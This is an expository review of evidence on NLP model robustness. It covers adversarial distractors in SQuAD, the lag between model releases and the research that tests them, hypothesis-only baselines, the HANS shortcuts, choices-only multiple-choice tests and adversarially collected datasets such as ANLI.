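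There was still a gap between models and people, however. A random distracting sentence lowered ReasoNet's score by 31 points and XLNet-Base's by 12, but people's by only 3.4. Larger models had the same problem. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that RoBERTa-Large scored 85.8% on the original questions and 70.3% on AddOneSent (these are labelled as accuracy, so they don't belong in the table above). AddSent scores need care because a new model can look more robust than it is on an attack designed for an old one. In the same paper, BERT-Large scored 62.8% when the researchers chose sentences to defeat a network from before BERT, and 55.9% when they chose them to defeat BERT-Large itself.

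A later paper doesn't always test a stronger model either. Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, ran the attack on ELECTRA-Small, a compact model from 2020, and its F1 fell from 83.9 to 29.2, a worse result than ReasoNet's. After Marcus fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small on paragraphs with four or five distracting sentences each, it scored above 70 on most of the attacks, so much of the weakness came from its training data.

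The best evidence about large language models comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers tested them on Jia and Liang's adversarial SQuAD questions and a second adversarial set, and found question-answering scores "substantially lower" than on ordinary questions. They found no such loss on PAWS, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and called this a substantial step beyond the previous generation. Both PAWS and the SQuAD attack exploit a model's tendency to treat shared words as shared meaning, but only the weakness on PAWS had gone by 2024. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted that from the original papers.

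GPT-4 was also still distracted by irrelevant text. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points when the researchers added four plausible but irrelevant paragraphs. This test is harder than Jia and Liang's, so the drop doesn't show how much GPT-4 improved on earlier models. All of these results are at least two years old, so although they are good evidence about the models of 2024, they are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

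### What the citations show

The award-winning *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) contains Bowman's main example of a misleading citation. Linzen wrote that when researchers test "current deep learning systems" on material unlike their training data, the systems' behaviour is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". He cited Jia and Liang, who tested only systems that predated BERT.

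Bowman's quotation omits a second study, by McCoy and colleagues, that Linzen cited for the same sentence. It found that BERT, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, was likely to conclude from "the detective followed the suspect" that the suspect followed the detective. So Linzen did have evidence about pretrained models. But BERT was about eighteen months old by then, and neither cited study covered the best system he discussed, Google's newer T5 model, which he notes had beaten BERT by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE.

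Linzen's sentence was probably still true, given how much a single distractor lowered RoBERTa-Large's score. Bowman rightly objects to the evidence cited for it. The first paper Linzen cited reports error rates twice as high as those of good models from 2019. Linzen's broader argument, that NLP should reward systems that learn from as little language as children do, doesn't depend on the SQuAD result. He commented on a draft of Bowman's paper.

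Bowman found similar statements in two other much-cited papers from 2020 and says there were more, but he didn't count them, so we can't say what share of the papers citing Jia and Liang misused the result.

He did use a small sample to measure a related problem, the time between a model's release and the publication of research on its weaknesses. He randomly chose ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median lag was nearly three years.

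Ten papers are enough for a rough conclusion. If half the papers in the track had studied newer models, a random ten would have included none of them about once in a thousand draws. If a fifth had, it would have happened about one time in nine. So newer models were uncommon in that track, though not necessarily absent. The share of papers studying BERT alone is much less certain, since five out of ten is compatible with anything from about 20% to 80%. Bowman later repeated the exercise for EMNLP, another large conference held late that year, and got a median of two years. Neither sample shows how many papers drew conclusions that newer models would have overturned.

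Bowman thought studies that tested only BERT might have missed a good deal. Researchers could generally have reused their BERT code to test the newer models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

### The lag since ChatGPT

Three studies from 2026 looked for a similar lag in evaluations of large language models, and all found one. They mostly cover applied research, so they don't show whether NLP's own analysis papers still lag.

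Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical literature. For the 5,775 where it was possible, they measured the time from the release of the newest model named in the title or abstract to publication. The average lag rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. Some increase was inevitable, because few old chatbots existed in early 2023. Medical researchers were moving to newer models, since the average would have reached almost 33 months if they had kept to their 2023 mix, but they moved too slowly to keep the lag constant.

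The eighteen-month figure may be too high. Bin Tareaf and colleagues group papers that say only "ChatGPT" with those on GPT-3.5, and this group has a median lag of two years. By 2025 someone using ChatGPT was usually getting a newer model, so some of these papers are probably less dated than they look. Gringras and Salahshoor had the same problem. They counted GPT-3.5 or older as the strongest model tested in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the rest said only "ChatGPT".

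Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, individually checked 40 studies from the year to July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which authors post before peer review. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures can't represent the whole field.

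The lags are mostly shorter than the three years Bowman found, but models now change more in a year. Iacono cites a software-repair benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5, released about fifteen months later, scored 74.9%. The two tests used different prompts and tools, so not all of the difference is due to the model. Even so, a paper reporting GPT-4o's score with the average lag in medicine would have appeared after GPT-5 was released.

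### Defences of studying older models

Bowman accepts that research on older models can be worthwhile, and that researchers need to reproduce earlier effects before they can explain them. Access is another reason to study older models, since anyone could download BERT and examine its parameters, while OpenAI did not release GPT-3's. That is a good reason to use them for research into how a model works internally, but studies that only compare questions with answers don't need access to parameters. For example, *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 models on altered SQuAD questions and compared the results with those of BERT, XLNet and DeBERTa. Access also can't explain why half of Bowman's sample stopped at BERT, since RoBERTa was just as open.

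Another defence is that careful work takes time, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues reject it for medical research. Randomised trials are slow, and the median trial in their collection used a model 21 months old, against three months for preprints. But among studies of model families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. The trials differed in how often they used a discontinued family, at 62% compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the lag comes from the choice of model, and that researchers could choose better.

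This doesn't follow. For a model family still in development, the paper appears to count the lag from the most recent release, so a slow trial that used the first version of GPT-4 gets much the same lag as a quick study of the latest one. A trial that began with a current model and took two years may well end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. The comparison also included only 22 trials, which the paper acknowledges is too few to rule out an effect of time.

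Iacono has simpler evidence that delays don't fully explain the use of older models. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had used models between 455 and 722 days old, even though no journal had held them up. A slow study can also include a late check on a newer model, but only three of the 40 studies Iacono examined clearly did so.

### When an old failure is evidence about a new model

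Some flaws do carry over from older models to newer ones, as distraction did from ReasoNet to Llama 3. But the PAWS result shows that others don't, so a researcher who wants to cite an old failure needs some reason to think current models share it.

The best evidence that an older model's failure still applies to current models is a rerun of the original test. Jia and Liang used only 1,000 questions, which a current model could answer easily in one run, and Iacono suggests retesting a few representative failures when a full repeat would cost too much. If nobody has done a rerun, the next best evidence is a series of results from several generations of models, spanning at least one change in how developers train them. Twelve of Jia and Liang's sixteen systems had played no part in designing the attack, so the results justified a general claim about the reading systems of 2017. That claim didn't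 extend to pretrained models, because none of the sixteen was pretrained in the way BERT was.

Knowing why an older model failed helps us judge newer models only if they share the cause. Linzen reports that BERT's indifference to word order varied widely between fine-tuning runs, and that adding training examples in which word order mattered reduced it. Such a flaw depends on the training set as much as on the kind of model, so the next training set may remove it. But a fix can also be narrower than it looks. When Jia and Liang retrained one system on their own distracting sentences, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2.

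Claims about the size of a failure also go out of date much faster than claims about its direction. The claim that distracting sentences lower scores held from 2017 to at least 2024, but the claim that they halve scores was wrong for good models by 2018. Iacono similarly argues that a single new release may overturn accuracy figures and claims that AI can or can't do something, while patterns of error sometimes persist after the score has changed.

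Linzen could have met this standard in May 2020. Results available since February showed that adding one irrelevant sentence, which hardly affects people, lowered the scores of BERT-Large, XLNet-Large and RoBERTa-Large by 15 to 18 points each. Citing these results would have supported his argument better than citing models of ReasoNet's generation, and would have made clear which models he meant.

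## Whether an artifact in the data shows that the model relies on it

A researcher who cites ReasoNet's errors as evidence about T5 has chosen the wrong model. It is also possible to choose the right model and misjudge it, by finding a shortcut in its training data and assuming that the model uses it. Three claims are easy to run together:

1. The dataset contains a shortcut.
2. A model could score well by using it.
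3. A particular model does use it, even when that model has everything it needs to do the task properly.

Gururangan and colleagues showed that SNLI contains shortcuts that let a simple classifier get 67% of the labels right without seeing the premise. Researchers have to test a network that reads both sentences to find out whether it uses the same shortcuts.

### What a hypothesis-only score can prove

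Suppose a classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores 67%, and a network that sees both sentences scores 90%. The network is right and the classifier wrong on at least 23% of the test set. If the classifier has found everything useful in the hypothesis, those 23 points must come from the premise. The comparison doesn't show how the network got the other 67 points. It may have used both sentences for all of them, the hypothesis alone for all of them, or both sentences for some and the hypothesis alone for the rest.

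The proviso matters because a better classifier can predict more labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that BERT's accuracy on SNLI is 70.1% with only the hypothesis and 88.3% with both sentences. These results lower the minimum from 23 points to 18.

A model can also need the premise without doing any inference. To demonstrate this, Feng and colleagues made two altered versions of SNLI. For one, they made three copies of each example, replaced the premises with "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction", one word per copy, and set the labels to match. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than guess on this version, while a model given the premise can copy the answer from it.

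Testing a premise-only model would expose that trick, so in the other version they split the answer between a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. If the premise has the code word A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. If the premise has C, then B means contradiction, D means entailment and F means neutral. Neither code word alone indicates the label, so when only the code words are left, every partial-input model scores at chance. A model that sees both can score 100% without knowing any English.

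Feng and colleagues found a milder case of the same problem in the real SNLI, where nobody had hidden code words. They gave the hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model now solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of them the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". BERT switched from entailment to contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in photo captions are usually smiling.

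They call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That is fair for "camera" but doubtful for their other example, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis describes a boy playing with toys. Either way, we can be certain that BERT needed more of the premise than its last noun for only about 14 of its 88 points. A low hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

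### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

The minimum is weak evidence of what a model usually does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They complained that researchers often dismissed a model's score as soon as a partial-input baseline did well on the same dataset. They pointed out that a person who learns a task from flawed examples will have to use the flaws if they see only half of each example, but may learn the task properly if they see all of it.

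They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and picked test examples that were likely to contain shortcuts, because a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had guessed the label correctly. Then they rewrote the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise had the girl walking an ox through a lush green field, so the label was contradiction. In the new premise, she rides the ox through the middle of the Sahara, so the label is entailment. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone will still choose contradiction.

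One author edited 50 examples for each possible change of label. The other labelled the results without seeing the old label or the intended one.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

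The average is 73%, and guessing would give 33%. The word-counting model scored only 16%, so the edits hadn't simply planted new giveaway words.

Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. On the unedited test, a model given only the new sentence scored 65%, and one given the full input scored 82%. On the edited examples, RoBERTa scored about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

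These results refute the claim that a model trained on SNLI must be ignoring the premise, but they don't quite support the "but they don't" of the paper's title. RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary SNLI examples, 18 points more than on the edited ones. Ambiguous edits probably explain some of that drop, because the two authors agreed on roughly 85% of the pairs, judging by their kappa of 0.78 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance). The rest may well come from cues in the hypothesis outweighing the premise.

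The change from neutral to entailment is the clearest sign of this. The paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%, but accuracy for this change was 42%. With 50 examples, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, so RoBERTa may have been doing no better than guessing there.

Srikanth and Rudinger say in their conclusion that a strong partial-input baseline can show only that a model *might* be ignoring the context. That describes their finding better than the title does. They tested RoBERTa, so we can't be very confident that the finding applies to the pre-BERT networks that Gururangan and colleagues tested.

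### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started instead with three shortcuts they suspected models of using, and built the HANS challenge set to test for them. A model using any of the three would treat shared wording as entailment.

| Shortcut | Assumption | Example where it fails | BERT when the label is entailment | BERT when it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
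| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

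HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs generated from each of 30 templates. Entailment is the right answer for half of them, and the only other label is non-entailment, so guessing gives 50%. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI.

This is evidence about what BERT does, because BERT received both sentences as input. It was nearly perfect where the shortcuts give the right answer and far below chance where they don't. That imbalance matters more than the low scores, because a model that merely had difficulty with the sentences would make mistakes on both labels, as people do. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, with about the same accuracy whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

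BERT did not apply the shortcuts everywhere. It got 39% right when the premise was of the form "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis was "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. McCoy and colleagues wrote only that the models' behaviour was consistent with having adopted the shortcuts.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" attributes most of the models' reliance on the overlap shortcut to their training data. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. Other research had shown that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. It seems that BERT had the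 grammatical information but that few examples in MultiNLI required it.

To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data and retrained BERT, which then scored 100% on every part of HANS. Its MultiNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the added examples. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they tried leaving some of them out of training. It still got every subject and object swap right when those were left out, but it got every passive wrong when those were left out. They also tested the retrained model on another team's dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. The extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences where the right answer was non-entailment, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

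It was therefore wrong to read the original scores as showing that BERT can't learn who did what to whom. But the claim that BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, relies on shared wording in sentences like these still holds. Niven and Kao's test with negated claims is similar evidence that BERT relied on cues, since they too tested it on full inputs in which the cues no longer helped.

### Larger models and rare counterexamples

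Scores on HANS improved quickly. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models of different sizes on MultiNLI and averaged five runs of each.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-Base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
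| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so these totals make the models look better than they are. RoBERTa-Large scores 77% in total, but it gets almost every entailment example right and only a little over half of the non-entailment examples.

Tu and colleagues studied why pretraining helps models avoid relying on word overlap, and found that it makes them much better at learning from rare counterexamples. MultiNLI's training set of 393,000 examples contains 727 counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, by their count. They ranked the non-entailment examples by overlap, removed them from the top down and retrained the models. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not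 hurt performance. Even with pretraining, the models needed the counterexamples to avoid the shortcut.

The models also needed longer training. BERT-Base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the training data, where researchers usually stop, but it kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. By training BERT-Base for longer, Tu and colleagues got 62.5% on HANS, compared with the 53.8% reported in earlier work. A model can therefore score poorly on HANS simply because its training ended too early.

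*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021) provides further support. They picked out the 63,390 MultiNLI examples that a simple word-based model never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Such examples tend to contradict the shortcuts. A second round of fine-tuning on them alone raised BERT's HANS score from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered its MultiNLI score by about one point. A second round on the same number of random examples raised the HANS score only to 63.6%.

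The improvement didn't extend to every shortcut. On the paraphrase test PAWS, RoBERTa-Large scored 39.5%, below the 50% a coin toss would give. Tu and colleagues attribute this to PAWS's longer, more complicated sentences, which take more counterexamples to learn. Models trained directly on HANS examples soon reached 100%, but even with nearly 12,000 PAWS examples they struggled to reach 90%.

### GPT-3 on the same tests

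If models pick up shortcuts during fine-tuning, a model that performs a task from a prompt should pick up fewer. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*. They gave the challenge sets to code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, with 16 ordinary examples in the prompt. The model scored 73.7% on PAWS, far above RoBERTa-Large. On AdvGLUE, which contains altered versions of standard test questions, it averaged 69.3%, against 62.1% for DeBERTa and 51.7% for RoBERTa, although both had beaten it on the unaltered questions.

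Neither scale nor prompting fully explains this success. Another version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 42.4% on PAWS with the same number of examples in its prompt.

On HANS, GPT-3 scored 75.3%, slightly below RoBERTa-Large. Si and colleagues emphasise that this was just 2.3 points below its MultiNLI score, where RoBERTa-Large's two scores were 12 points apart. That comparison flatters GPT-3, whose gap is small partly because it did much worse on MultiNLI. The scores for each shortcut are more informative:

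| Shortcut | GPT-3 when the label is entailment | GPT-3 when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| Constituent | 87.2% | 42.2% |

GPT-3 showed no sign of the overlap shortcut and did better on the examples designed to defeat it. Someone who cited HANS in 2022 as evidence that language models ignore word order would have been wrong about GPT-3. However, GPT-3 did show signs of the other two shortcuts, accepting "The artist slept" and similar conclusions more often than not.

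Si and colleagues suspect that these biases came from pretraining, since 16 examples seem too few to have taught them. GPT-3 may instead have used no shortcut and just handled words like "if" and "unless" badly. We can't tell which from the HANS scores alone.

### When two tests of reliance disagree

The same doubt applies to the fine-tuned models. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise. If a model treats shared wording as entailment, it should do badly on the non-entailment examples in both. RoBERTa-Large got 56.2% of them right on HANS and 93.6% on MultiNLI. BERT-Base got 12.9% and 82.5%.

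Their explanation starts from what it means for a cue to be misleading. They give each cue two probabilities:

Necessity = P( replacing the cue changes the label | the example has the cue and the label )

Sufficiency = P( adding the cue produces the label | the example has neither )

In film reviews, the director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. Changing "Spielberg" to another name shouldn't affect whether a review is positive, and a model whose answer changes has a flaw that is easy to detect. By contrast, removing the word "not" from a contradiction usually changes the label, though adding it elsewhere often won't produce a contradiction. The same is true of word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and changing "actor" to "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the entailment. Any competent reader uses cues like these,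 and a model that uses them goes wrong only if it treats them as sufficient.

It is hard to test whether a model treats word overlap as enough to predict entailment, because researchers can't keep the overlap and change the label without also changing something else in the sentence. HANS uses passives, relative clauses and words like "probably". Joshi and colleagues point out that such constructions are rare in MultiNLI's high-overlap examples. A model may therefore give the same wrong answer either because it relies on the overlap or because it didn't learn from fine-tuning how the new construction affects the label.

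HANS does overstate the problem for ordinary text, but the MultiNLI comparison may understate it. Up to a fifth of the words in a MultiNLI hypothesis there can be new, and one of them may be "not", a well-known shortcut to "contradiction". RoBERTa-Large could therefore get some of the 93.6% by relying on "not" instead of overlap. Still, even BERT-Base was right on more than four in five of these examples, so the claim that it calls any high-overlap pair an entailment is false. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that BERT and to a lesser extent RoBERTa fall back on overlap when a construction is unfamiliar.

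### Multiple-choice questions without the question

The same suspicion applies to large language models on multiple-choice tests. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from three popular benchmarks and gave four models only the answer choices, with a few worked examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat the score it would get by always picking the letter that is most often correct. Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% without the questions on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

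Memorisation was an obvious possible explanation, so Balepur and colleagues checked for it by restoring the question and making the choices useless, for example by leaving them blank. A model that had memorised the letter of the right answer could still give it, but the models hardly ever beat the baseline. Next they showed the models one choice at a time. In several cases this lowered the scores, so the models had been comparing the choices with one another.

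The models may also have been inferring the missing question from the answer choices. When LLaMA-2 was asked to guess the question and then answer it, there were 43 cases on the science test ARC in which it chose correctly and its question made sense. In 42% of these, the guessed question meant the same as the real one. Reconstructing a question from its answer choices takes thought, though it explains only part of the score.

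These results concern what models can do without the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models ignore the question when it is present. They searched existing datasets for pairs of questions that could share the same two choices but have different answers, such as one question answered by "the sun" and another by "the rain". A model that ignores the question can get only half of these right. Balepur and Rudinger ranked twelve models on the original questions and on 820 questions with shared choices, and the rankings were almost the same. With five examples in the prompt, about 62 of the 66 pairs of models kept the same order.

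Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models do not rely on choices-only shortcuts when they have the question. The stable ranking does not establish this, because if all twelve models relied on the choices to a similar degree, they would all lose points and keep their places. It does show that no model had reached a high rank by relying on the choices much more than the others.

Newer models still do well without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All twelve beat chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Writing out reasoning before answering significantly improved scores in 25 of 36 cases when the models had the question, and in 15 of 36 when they didn't.

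The gap between scores with and without the question can be interpreted like the gap between 67% and 90% on SNLI. It was wide on ARC and on MMLU, a test of college subjects, so the models must have been using the questions a good deal. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately. Those models may still have been relying on artifacts, although this isn't proved. The gap widened when they reasoned before answering.

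Balepur and colleagues then read 180 samples of the reasoning three models gave on ARC when they saw only the answer choices. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question, much as a student with partial knowledge would. Shallow reasoning was associated with wrong answers. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was correct and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

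A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and leaked test questions could explain some of the good guesses. But the reasoning passed three standard checks, including whether it mentioned giveaways that the researchers had planted among the choices. The reasoning is useful evidence against the assumption that a model that succeeds without seeing the question must be using a shortcut.

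### Planted shortcuts in recent models

Some large language models still rely on shortcuts. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) added one irrelevant statement to each reasoning problem, chosen to attract a model that was following word overlap, position or negation. On average, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 chose the added statement more often than they chose irrelevant statements in the original problems. The models had the full problem, so the result shows that they actually used the shortcuts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more sensitive to position than GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

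Explicit hints have less effect on the latest reasoning models, at least in one small test. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of 50 arithmetic problems per model, with hints such as an appeal to authority or to what other people had answered. GLM-5.3 used the hint as a shortcut in five problems and deepseek-v4-flash in none. With so few problems, the true rates could be as high as 21% and 7%. In all five cases the hint was correct, so GLM-5.3 got the right answer and its score did not show that it had taken the shortcut.

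Researchers who train a model themselves can plant a shortcut and see whether the model learns it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports on models that learned to solve arithmetic problems in steps. The models skipped the intermediate step more often on problems containing a number that made zero a likely answer.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) best demonstrates that a model need not learn a shortcut present in its training data. The researchers trained an AI agent on a mixture of factual questions, which call for a web search, and maths problems, which call for running code. In one experiment, they added a meaningless marker to some of the factual questions. When they later put the marker on maths problems, the agent's pointless searches rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another.

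They then reversed the arrangement and put code-related markers on the maths problems in training. When these markers appeared on factual questions, the agent's use of code hardly changed on one test and rose by at most 3.8 points on another. The imbalance in the training data was identical in both experiments, so someone who had examined only that data would have given the same warning about both markers. During training, the agent had improved steadily at the factual questions but barely at the maths, which may be why it learned only the search shortcut.

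## What a low score on an adversarial test set means

McCoy and colleagues chose three shortcuts in advance and wrote HANS to expose them. Researchers who collect a test set adversarially don't need a theory of what a model does wrong, because they keep the questions it misses. A low score on such a test is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions.

### Collecting and filtering

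In adversarial collection, people search for a model's mistakes. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a well-known dataset this way, usually called ANLI. They paid crowd workers to follow these steps:

1. A worker gets a short passage and a label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but might fool the model.
2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees how probable it thought each label was.
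3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times after that. If it is wrong, the worker suggests why.
4. Two other people check the label, and a third breaks any tie.

The test set consists entirely of confirmed mistakes. In one, the passage contrasts melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. The writer and two checkers chose contradiction, and the third checker chose neutral.

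Adversarial filtering replaces the writers with a program. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it to build *SWAG*, a set of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right answer was the ending of the real next caption, and a language model generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question. They trained simple classifiers on part of the data to spot the real ending by its style, such as length and word choice. In the rest of the data, they replaced easily spotted wrong endings with harder ones. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People still got 88% of the finished questions right, while the models of the time scored below 60%. But *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites SWAG as a dataset that BERT soon "solved".

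A later method, AFLite, filters a finished dataset. It trains many weak classifiers on a strong model's internal representations of random subsets of the examples, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few such examples remain. An example may be easy because it contains a shortcut or because the strong model's representation captures its meaning, and AFLite removes it in either case.

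### Shared errors

Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions right, and researchers turn its 100 errors into a new test. A scores 0% on it. A would also have scored 0% if it had got 990 questions right and the researchers had made the test from its ten errors.

Model B also gets 900 of the original questions right. Its score on the new test depends on how many of its errors it shares with A:

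B's score = 1 − ( errors B shares with A / errors A made )

If B shares 60 of its errors with A, it scores 40%. If it shares only ten, it scores 90%. Ten is the number to expect if the two models' errors are unrelated, because B gets a tenth of all questions wrong. B is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference in its score reflects how many errors it shares with A. A less accurate model can even score higher than B does in the first case. Model C got only 800 of the original questions right, but it scores 70% because it shares only 30 errors with A.

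Bowman points out that the same thing could happen to a person. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some people have argued that it does. A careful reader who gives the minority answer to 50 questions in 1,000 would score 0% on a test made of those 50. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

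This problem gets worse as models improve, because a larger share of their remaining errors are on disputed questions. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 of the MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found all of them at least somewhat open to interpretation. In one case, 31 of 100 people agreed with the model. A test made from that model's errors would largely measure whether it agrees with the majority.

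ANLI's target models were much weaker and still made many clear mistakes. A linguist who reviewed 500 questions from each round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or badly labelled, so disputed labels can't explain much of the low scores on ANLI. Mistakes that other models share with the target models can explain more of them.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues repeated the collection twice, each time against a stronger model that they had trained on the earlier rounds.

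| Round | Target | Passages | Attempts that produced a confirmed error | Target's score on the finished test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 19.3% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, with more training data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 8.6% | 20.4% |

The last two columns describe the same models. People trying to fool BERT produced a confirmed error in fewer than one attempt in five, yet BERT scored 0.0% on the test built from the successful attempts. The first figure is much more informative because it also counts the attempts that failed to fool BERT.

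In the later rounds, the program picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so a question that fooled one might not fool the others. The models still scored well below 33%, the score expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues inferred that the workers had found weaknesses common to that whole class of model. That seems right, but a score below chance also clearly reflects how the researchers selected the questions.

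Being the target greatly lowered a model's score. After fine-tuning on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT and RoBERTa were only about four points apart on MultiNLI. On round 1, where BERT was the target, BERT scored 0.0% and RoBERTa scored 47.6%. After further training that included the round 1 data, BERT scored 32.6% on round 2 and RoBERTa, now the target, scored 19.3%.

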